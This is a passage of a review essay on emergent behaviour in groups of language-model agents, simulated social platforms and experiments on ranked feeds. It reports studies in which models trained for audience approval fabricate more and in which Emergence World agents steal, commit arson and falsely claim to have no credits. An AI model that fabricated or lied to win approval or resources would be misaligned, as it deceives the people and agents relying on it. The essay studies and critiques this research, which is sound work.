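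The reversal disappears if there are only two agents. If each starts with a 40% chance of choosing A, both choose A on the first try with probability 0.16 and both choose B with probability 0.36. They disagree with probability 0.48, and under the rule they then settle on A 69% of the time. Their overall chance of settling on A is 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.69 = 0.49, so B remains slightly more likely. As with the Llama agents, only a larger group reliably overturns the individual preference.

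To find out whether an agreement will last, the researchers calculate whether a small deviation from it grows or shrinks. In the simple case, a few agents choosing A can upset agreement on B, but not the other way round. Some of the real models behave like this. In other cases, agreement on either word is stable, and the starting point determines which word the group settles on. The outcome is still certain in a very large group, because the share of agents choosing each word at the start is nearly the same in every run. In Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, so large groups remain mixed.

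Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, meaning a mismatch between individual and group preferences, not a departure from human values. Neither word in a pair is the right answer. Group size had similar effects when agents also exchanged short explanations. The experiments did not include groups that mix different models, or networks in which each agent meets only certain others.

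### Seven agents and a scarce resource

Agents in the naming game gain by doing the same thing, but when a resource is scarce, they may gain by doing the opposite of what most others do. The economist W. Brian Arthur introduced a classic version of this problem in 1994, in which people want to go to a bar only if it won't be crowded. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied a similar game with seven agents and a resource that had room for between one and six of them.

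In each round, each agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If no more than *C* agents try, those that tried get +1 and those that held back get −1. If more than *C* try, the resource is overloaded and the rewards are reversed.

The agents run on six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, one of them used twice. Each model reads the number of attempts in recent rounds and predicts the next number. The surrounding program adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the numbers from 0 to *C*, which yields a forecast *f* that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition *p* between 0 and 1. It tries with probability

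*p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

If the forecast is 0.7, an agent with *p* = 0.9 tries with probability 0.66, and an agent with *p* = 0.1 with probability 0.34. The first mostly follows its model's forecast, and the second mostly does the opposite. Learning changes only *p*, not the language model. Johnson compared five versions of the group:

1. Identical agents that try independently with probability *C*/*N*
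2. Identical agents that adjust their dispositions
3. Agents with different models that always follow the forecast
4. Agents with different models that adjust their dispositions
5. The same as version 4, but with agents that also form groups

When *C* was below 4, version 1 had the fewest overloads and version 2 the most. Versions 4 and 5 did best when *C* was 4 or more, and had almost no overloads when it was 5 or 6. The curves crossed near *C*/*N* = 0.5, as they did with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that more sophisticated agents do harm when resources are scarce but help when resources are abundant.

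Version 1 is a hard baseline to beat under scarcity because its agents' behaviour already depends on the capacity. Each agent tries with probability *C*/*N*, so on average *C* of them try. The agents in versions 3 to 5 never see *C* either, but it affects them because the program uses it to calculate the forecast. The table shows how often demand would exceed capacity in some simple cases without any language model.

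| Capacity | Each agent tries with probability *C*/7 | Each agent tosses a fair coin | Blocks of 3, 3 and 1, with a fair coin for each | One block of 7 with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 13% | 50% |

Agents that toss fair coins do worse than the baseline up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 onwards, so this comparison also has a crossover near *C*/*N* = 0.5. The crossover arises because the baseline adjusts to capacity, whereas an average of 3.5 coin-tossing agents try to use the resource whatever its capacity, so it requires no intelligence, learning or groups. Similarly, an average of 3 to 4 of Johnson's most sophisticated agents tried to use the resource even when there was room for more. At a capacity of 1, these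 agents overloaded it 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% for coin tosses.

Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give the cars identical, cheap software. To perform like version 1, however, the software has to contain the ratio of charging stations to cars, 2/7.

### Groups and variance

In version 5, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and a single agent. Johnson explains the effect of grouping through the variance of demand. If a block of *g* agents acts together on the toss of a fair coin, it adds either *g* attempts or none, so its variance is *g*²/4. The variances of independent blocks add up, so blocks of 3, 3 and 1 have a total variance of 19/4, while a single block of 7 has a variance of 49/4. Demand therefore varies less when the agents split into groups than when they all act together.

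According to Johnson, this is why grouping reduced overloads when the resource was scarce. In the experiments with 15 agents, grouping reduced the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the group, but raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

The variance figures are correct, but lower variance doesn't always mean fewer overloads. If average demand is 3.5 and capacity is 2, demand must fall well below average to avoid an overload. In the table, the single block of 7 has the highest variance and overloads the resource 50% of the time at that capacity, compared with 75% for the three blocks. Seven independent agents have the lowest variance, 7 on the same scale, and overload it most often, at 77%.

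Blocks of 3, 3 and 1 agents cause fewer overloads than independent agents when the resource is scarce and more when it is abundant. This matches the direction of Johnson's results, but it happens because grouping raises the variance rather than lowering it. The table is only a rough guide, since Johnson's agents did not toss fair coins and the two larger groups tended to act in opposite ways. It also doesn't explain why version 2 did worst when the resource was scarce.

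The groups are not emergent in the sense used here. Johnson wrote a rule under which agents build up loyalty to their group and, if that loyalty falls too low, move to the group whose disposition best matches their own. The agents' starting dispositions were also evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with three above 0.5, three below and one exactly at 0.5, so a split into 3, 3 and 1 was likely. Johnson reports that the crossover persisted with random starting dispositions, but acknowledges that it is unknown whether such agents would form groups without the rule.

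Agents that profit while the system fails may do so mostly by not using the resource. At a capacity of 1, the agents in version 5 that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds. Since 91.5% of rounds were overloaded, at least about nine-tenths of those wins must have come from holding back while others overloaded the resource. An agent that never used it could have done just as well.

Agents running on large commercial models also struggle with this kind of game. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found that such agents often did worse than if they had tossed coins, and that more capable agents caused more failures. According to Johnson, the models were GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results support the title's claim about intelligence better than those from the seven small models, which only predict a digit while a formula does the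 rest.

### What the three designs can show

Removing the other agents can test whether an effect is collective. Wei and colleagues did this for persuasion, and fabrication still increased. In the naming game, a model without partners may have no preference, or may even prefer the opposite of what the group chooses. The group's choice therefore cannot be predicted from a single agent's first choice, although it follows from how that agent would respond to every possible history. Johnson's overloads require several agents by definition, so the useful comparison is with simpler agents. Agents that choose by coin toss reproduce the crossover.

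| | El and Zou | Flint and colleagues | Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes during the experiment | The model's weights | Each agent's memory of five interactions | Each agent's disposition and, in version 5, its group |
| How agents affect each other | No other agent learns or responds | Each sees its partner's choice | Total demand determines everyone's reward |
| Strongest conclusion | Training for approval can make a model fabricate more, depending on the model and audience | Interaction can create or reverse a bias, depending on group size | Overloads depend heavily on how average demand compares with capacity |
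| Main gap | No competing learner and no control for fine-tuning | Two words and identical agents | The baseline has the capacity built in and the grouping rule is written by hand |

None of the three studies tests whether competition between learning models makes them less honest. That would require at least two sellers that keep training against each other in front of the same audience. A seller trained alone for the same number of steps would show how much fabrication arises from the audience without competition, and one fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would show the effect of fine-tuning itself. The experiment should also vary the number of sellers, following Flint and colleagues, since two may behave differently from twenty. It would still lack the followers and reposts of simulated networks of users, and it would not measure how agents divide up a task, which a group guessing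 game can do.

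## Simulated social platforms populated by language models

On a social platform, people choose whom to follow and those choices affect what they see next, whereas in the naming game the program decides who meets whom. Researchers study this process on small artificial platforms where every user is a language-model agent. They can change the feed for all users at once and restart the simulation with the same population, which outsiders can't do on X or Facebook.

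The agents usually get their opinions from a survey. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform of 500 agents that works roughly like this:

1. The program picks a respondent from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, and turns the answers into a persona made up of sentences such as "You are a strong Democrat."
2. A language model adds an occupation and hobbies, and writes a short public biography.
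3. At each step, a randomly chosen agent reads some news headlines and a timeline of ten posts. It either shares a headline with a comment or reposts something.
4. An agent that reposts can then decide whether to follow the author.
5. Half of each timeline comes from accounts the agent already follows, so every new tie changes what it sees later.

A network grows over thousands of steps. The agents receive no reward for attracting followers, and their weights never change. Each choice is the language model's prediction of what the person described in the persona would do.

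### The E-I index

The E-I index (external–internal index) measures how far a network divides into groups:

E-I = (ties between groups − ties within groups) / all ties

If 2 of 10 ties connect a Democrat with a Republican and the other 8 stay within a party, the index is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. It is −1 if no tie crosses party lines and 1 if every tie does. Adding 1 to the index and dividing by 2 gives the share of ties that cross, here 20%.

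An index of 0 means indifference to party only if the groups are equally large. If 80% of users are Democrats and everyone follows people at random, only 32% of ties cross party lines, so the index is −0.36.

### The base platform and six changes

Larooij and Törnberg ran the base platform five times for 10,000 steps, using GPT-4o-mini. The average E-I index was −0.84, so about 8% of ties linked different groups. The Gini coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The most popular 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts, and most posts received none. Two other language models gave the same overall pattern.

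More partisan agents also tended to have more followers and reposts, but the correlations were weak, at 0.11 and 0.09. Partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts, and in one of the five runs its correlation with follower count was only 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute all three patterns to a self-reinforcing loop. A repost shows a user's post to new readers, some of them follow that user, and the user's next post starts with a larger audience. If agents choose emotionally charged partisan posts to repost, the network grows around the users who write them.

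The researchers then tested six changes that other scholars had proposed, each in a more extreme form than a company would likely adopt. The first four applied only to the half of the timeline that came from accounts the agent did not follow.

| Version | What changes | Followers of the most popular agent | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 203 | – |
| Chronological | The newest posts come first | 56 | Follower Gini falls to 0.51 and repost Gini to 0.73; extremity and influence correlate more strongly |
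| Downplay dominant voices | Posts with few reposts get priority | 132 | Inequality falls somewhat |
| Boost the other party | Posts by political opponents get priority | 188 | Little change |
| Bridging | Posts that score high on empathy and reasoning get priority | 168 | E-I rises to −0.74; extremity matters less; inequality rises slightly |
| Hide statistics | Agents can't see repost or follower counts | 190 | Agents follow and repost more readily |
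| Hide biographies | Agents can't see the author's biography when deciding whether to follow | 192 | Little change |

None of the changes fixed all three problems. Even the bridging feed, which reduced segregation the most, left 87% of ties within groups. Its average index of −0.74 equals that of one of the five base runs, so a researcher who ran each version only once might have seen no improvement.

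### Engagement-based ranking in the base feed

Five of the ten posts in each base timeline came from strangers, and the program favoured strangers' posts with many reposts. This is a simple form of engagement-based ranking, although Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". The chronological version shows how much the ranking contributed.

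Some inequality would arise by chance. Agents had 6.9 followers on average, and if those followers had been distributed at random, the Gini coefficient would have been about 0.21. Posts had only 1.1 reposts on average, so a random distribution would have left many with none, and the coefficient would have been about 0.50. The chronological feed removed about half of the inequality above these baselines, for both followers and reposts. Inequality beyond chance therefore occurred without engagement-based ranking, but ranking roughly doubled it.

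Segregation did not fall under the chronological feed, so in this simulation it does not depend on engagement-based ranking. The correlation between extremity and influence rose, and Larooij and Törnberg suggest this may be because extreme posts stand out more in a neutral feed.

Part of the rise could also come from how a correlation is calculated. It measures the advantage of extreme agents relative to the overall spread in follower counts. In the base version, a few agents have up to 200 followers, and this wide spread can hide a small advantage. If the spread halves while extreme agents gain as many extra followers as before, the correlation doubles. Reporting how many extra followers an extreme agent gains under each feed would be more informative.

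### Removing partisan statements from the personas

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) used the same platform framework but varied the personas. Törnberg co-authored both the original study and this paper, its most direct challenge.

The full personas contain three kinds of explicitly partisan statement: the agent's party, its vote in 2020, and what it loves and hates. The loves and hates come from survey questions that ask people to rate parties, politicians and organisations from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more becomes "You love", a rating of 10 or less becomes "You hate", and ratings in between are left out. The researchers removed the three kinds of statement one at a time, but kept the agent's ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues it considered most important.

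Each version of the simulation ran ten times, with 500 agents and 5,000 steps per run. Two studies of Twitter provided a comparison. In one, which covered about 4,000 American legislators, 21.5% of ties crossed party lines. In the other, which covered people who followed politicians in 2012, the cross-party rates were 33% for liberals and 20% for conservatives. Before each simulation, the agents answered a questionnaire about the parties, so that their answers could be compared with those of the people their personas were based on.

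| Statements removed | Feelings about the parties, compared with the survey | Cross-party following, compared with Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gap between own and other party about 15 points too wide | Almost none |
| Loves and hates | Matches | Still almost none |
| Loves, hates and party | Gap too narrow | Republicans close, Democrats too low |
| Loves, hates, party and vote | Gap too narrow | Democrats close, Republicans a worse match than before |

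No version matched every benchmark. With the full personas, even before interacting with anyone, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent described Democrats the same way.

Removing the partisan statements from only the public biographies had little effect. The persona in an agent's own prompt mattered much more than what the agent could see about others. The main results came from GPT-4o-mini, and three other models behaved similarly.

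Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience, or how prominent a topic is in someone's mind. People who rarely think about politics still answer survey questions about it. In a persona, each answer becomes a permanent instruction, and the language model acts on it whenever it selects posts to repost or accounts to follow.

The researchers tested this idea by adding an arbitrary sentence to each agent's prompt, telling half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. The extra sentence did not reduce political segregation. As the researchers removed political statements, however, the network increasingly divided over soccer, though never as sharply as it had over politics.

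Giving a model more detail about a person may not help either. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had language models reply to political posts in place of 1,186 real users of X. When DeepSeek was told only that a user was politically neutral, 71% of its replies were neutral. When it was given the user's biography and past posts instead, only 13% were. The added detail made the models more consistent with partisan users' views, but also made them more extreme and more toxic. Michailidis and colleagues hope that personas based on interviews, in which people bring up what matters to them, would do better.

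### Which conclusions survive

The findings of Michailidis and colleagues weaken the claim about segregation most. Larooij and Törnberg attributed segregation to the architecture of social media, but Michailidis and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and removed most of the segregation by editing the prompts. An agent told in its prompt that it hates the other party can avoid following that party's members without any feedback loop. By the definition of emergence used here, much of the segregation was not emergent, because it followed almost directly from the agents' instructions.

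The finding that cross-party exposure doesn't help is also in doubt, because the full personas may have fixed the agents' behaviour too firmly for exposure to change it. In the main runs by Michailidis and colleagues, the feed boosted posts from the other party throughout, and agents with milder personas did form cross-party ties. To know whether the feed helped them do so, one would have to compare it with other feeds using the same milder personas.

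Extremity also brought fewer reposts once the partisan statements were gone, so the original correlation, already weak, depends partly on the personas too.

The result about unequal attention is more credible. No persona included an instruction to prefer popular posts. Michailidis and colleagues did not test whether the inequality depends on the partisan statements, but the Pólya urn produces unequal shares even when the posts are identical, which gives a reason to expect inequality without any politics. The comparison between the base and chronological feeds used the same kind of personas for both, so its direction is fairly credible, although the size of the drop might differ with other personas.

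The milder personas aren't a trustworthy model of Twitter either. Removing statements from the personas raises cross-party following from almost nothing, so some version will probably come close to any given benchmark. Matching one number is therefore weak evidence that the agents behave like people. The benchmarks are also imperfect, because legislators and people who follow politicians are not typical users.

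Michailidis and colleagues propose eight rules for future studies:

1. Publish the exact persona prompt and the rules that turn survey answers into sentences.
2. Report an agent's private persona separately from what other agents can see.
3. State which attributes are meant to direct behaviour.
4. Remove parts of the persona, singly and together, and test the effect over many random seeds.
5. Rewrite the persona in other forms while keeping the information the same.
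6. Compare the results with several real-world findings and report the failures.
7. Repeat the work with several language models.
8. Vary whatever the conclusion is about.

A study that draws conclusions about a platform's architecture has to vary the architecture while holding the personas fixed. Larooij and Törnberg varied the feed this way, but not the loop between reposting and following that they blame for the problems. They could have tested the loop by letting agents meet potential contacts at random instead of through reposts.

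The fifth rule matters because writing a persona as prose instead of a bulleted list changed cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points in work that Michailidis and colleagues cite.

### Four conditions for an agent society

Simulations can also be useful without resembling people, since AI agents may soon form societies of their own. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that researchers should study these for their own sake. They set four conditions for a society of agents:

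- Each agent pursues its own objective, or its user's, even when this conflicts with what others want. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that all serve one software project don't qualify.
- The agents live under shared rules, with consequences for breaking them.
- The agents make their own decisions. Trading programs that carry out a fixed strategy form a society of firms, not of agents.
- Many agents interact over a long time. Chatbots serve huge numbers of people but do not influence one another.

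According to Lee and colleagues, no existing system meets all four criteria. Social simulations rarely give agents objectives that can conflict. Market experiments do, but often with only two sellers and a fixed way of interacting. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, has many agents, but researchers can't tell from its public posts how much the agents' owners direct them.

Larooij and Törnberg's platform is of limited use for studying rewards because its agents have no objectives. They have opinions but gain nothing from being popular, so they have no reason to learn which posts attract attention, and the race for clicks in the clickbait game can't occur. Engagement still affects the platform because it shapes the feed and agents take account of the repost and follower counts they can see.

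The four conditions are less useful for deciding whether a group pattern is real. Schelling's counters follow a fixed rule and have no government, yet they separate. Lee and colleagues also set no minimum size, so it is unclear when a system would meet the last condition.

### Emergence World

A simulation by the company Emergence AI comes closer on objectives, rules and autonomy, but has only ten agents per world. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed the agents in a virtual town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools for actions ranging from writing a blog to burning down a building. Each agent had a role and a goal, needed credits to recharge its energy, and died if its energy ran out. A proposal that won 70% approval could change the town's constitution, create an agent or remove one.

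The researchers compared five worlds over 15 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran all ten agents in one world, and Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran another. The fifth world mixed the four models. All ten Claude agents survived, with no recorded punches, thefts or arson. All ten Gemini agents also survived, but they kept committing crimes. Grok's agents fought, and all died within four days. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes, never voted and also died out. Three agents survived in the mixed world.

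Fortune (2026) described the project as a test of what kind of world each model builds, and contrasted Claude's zero crimes with Grok's 183. Akkil and colleagues say they are not ranking the models statistically. They ran each set-up several times and found the general outcome consistent, but they report only one "representative" run for each and don't say how many they did or how much the runs varied.

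Ten agents in one world affect one another, so they are not ten independent tests. In Grok's world, one agent punched another within hours, the victim hit back, and thefts and threats followed. If an early accident can set off such a chain, two runs of the same model could end very differently. Even if the four models were equally capable and every world had a 50% chance of dying out, one run of each model would produce a mixture of survival and extinction seven times out of eight.

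If repeated runs gave the same result, this explanation would be much less likely, so the missing numbers matter. A single run shows only that an outcome is possible, and even ten extinctions in ten runs would be compatible with a true survival rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when all ten roles were played by Grok, but in only 0.4% in the mixed world, where it played three. Akkil and colleagues interpret this as restraint learned from better-behaved neighbours. However, two of the agents in the early fights, Flora and Anchor, ran on Gemini in the mixed world, so the drop could reflect the roles, the neighbours or chance.

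Agents running on the same model differed just as much. In the mixed world, Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions and Anchor in 0.6%. Akkil and colleagues could separate the effects of model and role by repeating the mixed world many times and rotating the models through the roles.

Their best example of neighbours changing an agent's behaviour is Kade, a risk researcher running on Claude. Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the Claude-only world. In the mixed world, it threatened Flora once and stole from it twice after Flora burned down its home. Those were its only violations in 4,122 actions there, and at that rate it would commit none in 1,826 actions about a quarter of the time. The other nine agents in the Claude-only world committed no crimes either, so the difference may well be real, but all three violations came from one feud with Flora.

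The ranking also depends on what one counts. Claude's world had the most confirmed lies about money, with 18 cases of an agent falsely claiming to have no credits when asking for help. Grok's world had four. But Claude's agents lived for 15 days and Grok's for about four, so both worlds had roughly one such lie a day. The same lie told to five agents also counted as five lies.

The instructions may explain some of the violence. Each agent's prompt listed punching among the ways to increase its influence, but also described physical violence as criminal. Anchor's role description also recommended physical confrontations. Every world used the same text, so the differences between worlds could partly reflect how each model handles a contradictory prompt. Researchers could place one non-learning copy of each model among neighbours that follow a fixed script to measure how much violence occurs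 before the agents begin to influence one another.

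## Experiments with people on ranked feeds

The Pólya urn and the simulated platforms both distribute attention very unequally. The Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), tested whether people do the same. On its website, 14,341 visitors, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

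Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs, and every download count started at zero.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in a randomly ordered grid. The second time, visitors who saw download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which is the simplest form of engagement-based ranking. Both times, the Gini coefficient of downloads was higher in all eight worlds than among visitors who saw no counts. Inequality was greater with the sorted column than with the grid.

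Hits also became harder to predict. For each song, the researchers calculated the difference in its share of downloads between each pair of worlds, then averaged those differences. A song with 2%, 6% and 10% of downloads in three worlds, for example, would score (4 + 4 + 8)/3, or about 5.3 percentage points. Scores were higher when visitors saw counts, and higher still with the sorted column. Quality still mattered, since the songs that did best among visitors without counts seldom did badly elsewhere and the least popular seldom became hits, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

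Visitors may have trusted other people's taste, or they may have started at the top of the column. Either behaviour gives popular items more clicks. Later experiments used real social media feeds, where posts differ in tone as well as popularity and each reader sees a different ranking.

### What the ranking selects

An audit compares the posts one ranking selects for a person with those another would have selected. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-based ranking, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

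The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than chronological tweets, both by 0.24 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size puts the average algorithmic tweet above about 59% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. After reading them, users felt somewhat worse about their opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

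Users valued the algorithm's selection only slightly more than the chronological one overall, and they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The researchers then re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by whether the user had asked for more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets by opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards opponents fell sharply, and the feed did not fill up with tweets from the reader's own side.

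A later audit of X measured values instead of tone. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users how important they found 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then ranked the values by their importance to each user and, separately, by how strongly X promoted posts expressing them. The correlation between two rankings is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other.

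The values expressed in posts by accounts people followed correlated moderately with their own, at 0.30 on average. The values that X promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). This correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead the ranking algorithm to show people posts that conflict with their values. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to their values, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to argue, and the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. Arguing with a post could therefore bring a user more posts of the same kind, and so more arguments.

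The researchers did not intervene to test this self-reinforcing loop, and their evidence about replies is thin. They recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, of which 6.8%, or about 65, would be replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) gives the idea some support. It quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as calling the reply predictor the largest contributor to "ragebait". Bier added that X had since boosted predicted replies to friends' posts 15-fold, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

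Researchers can also audit a feed with bots. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used bots primed with one party's content. TikTok showed these bots more videos attacking the other party than praising their own. The attack videos had more views and likes in total, but roughly the same engagement per view, so their high totals may reflect how often TikTok showed them. In that case, a ranking algorithm that used these totals to measure appeal would partly be measuring the effect of its own earlier rankings.

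### Switching the algorithm off and on

To find out whether a feed changes lasting attitudes, researchers have to assign people to different feeds and wait, because audits measure only what people see and, at most, how they feel just afterwards. The largest early experiments took place on Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, more untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly.

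Other Meta experiments had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics and found no effect on polarisation. In other experiments, removing reshared posts or political advertisements also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) pointed out that Guess and colleagues had tested only the effect of switching an algorithm off. Switching it off will do nothing if the algorithm has already changed people and the change lasts. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier's team randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed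 the final survey.

The table gives the results as percentages for each combination of old and new feed. The figure for policy priorities is the average share of a person's top issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
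| Investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Negative about Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on all these questions. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a standard error small enough to rule out a 0.12 shift in the opposite direction. A small sample can't explain this result, because about three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment.

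After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along, as one would expect if the algorithm has most of its effect early and the effect then persists. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons based on random assignment, because people had chosen their original feeds. Those originally on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for traits they had not measured.

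Gauthier and colleagues traced part of the persistence to the accounts people followed. The algorithmic feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did (27% against 22%) and fewer by news organisations (11% against 27%). People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Among participants who let a browser extension record their feeds, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found there.

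Neither switch changed how people felt about the two parties or which party they supported. Because the researchers tested the algorithm as a whole, the experiment can't show whether the conservative tilt came from rewarding engagement or from something else in X's system.

### Reordering posts by what they contain

Other researchers have kept the platform's feed and moved only certain posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this for 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing party compared with one's own. The experiment worked as follows:

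1. A browser extension intercepted the feed before the user saw it and sent the posts to a server.
2. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile.
3. For three days the extension changed nothing. About a tenth of the posts people saw were hostile.
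4. For the next seven days it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, and inserted extra ones that agreed with the user's politics for another. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged order.
5. Before and after, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their controls (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The direction is more certain, because opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions.

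The two effects were similar in size, which is a little puzzling because the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one group but raised it by only 23% in the other. This could be chance, or posts that attack the other party from the reader's own side may have more influence than the average hostile post. Anger and sadness also fell with less exposure and rose with more in short surveys inside the feed, but not in the survey after the experiment. Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly.

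Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for six months around the 2024 election. They assigned 9,386 desktop users to an unchanged feed or to one of five alternatives:

- constructive posts, such as those showing compassion or curiosity, ranked higher
- constructive posts ranked higher and toxic ones lower
- political posts replaced by ones that challenge stereotypes about the parties
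- political posts replaced by ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats
- added news from 95 credible outlets across the political range

Across all five feeds, participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which narrowed the gap between the two by 1.5 degrees. Polarisation on the researchers' full index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Individually, only the feed with added news and the one that also lowered toxic posts had significant effects, of about 0.04 standard deviations each. Support for political violence, empathy for opponents and knowledge of the news did not change significantly, and people rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse.

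The reduction in polarisation was only just significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If the feeds had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The result is more credible because all five feeds moved polarisation in the same direction, though they share a control group and so are not independent evidence, and because Piccardi and colleagues found something similar. The two results are not quite comparable, since the 1.5-degree change is in the gap between two ratings and the 2.1-degree change is in one of those ratings.

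Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. X's own ranking therefore did not maximise these users' desktop time, and a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce use.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

All these experiments started from a commercial ranking whose exact reward the researchers did not control, but Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders write their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the management researcher William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third, which they call "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific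 users.

The engagement-based feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase in political posts alone after the election, so the 80% figure may apply to outrage. Because the researchers wrote the ranking themselves, this is the clearest evidence that rewarding engagement is enough to increase such posts, regardless of a platform owner's preferences.

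Users of the engagement-based feed also came to overestimate how much people in their network disliked the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Very few participants reacted to toxic posts. A small minority of users produce most of the toxic posts and most of the reactions to them, and a ranking that counts reactions then shows those posts to everyone else.

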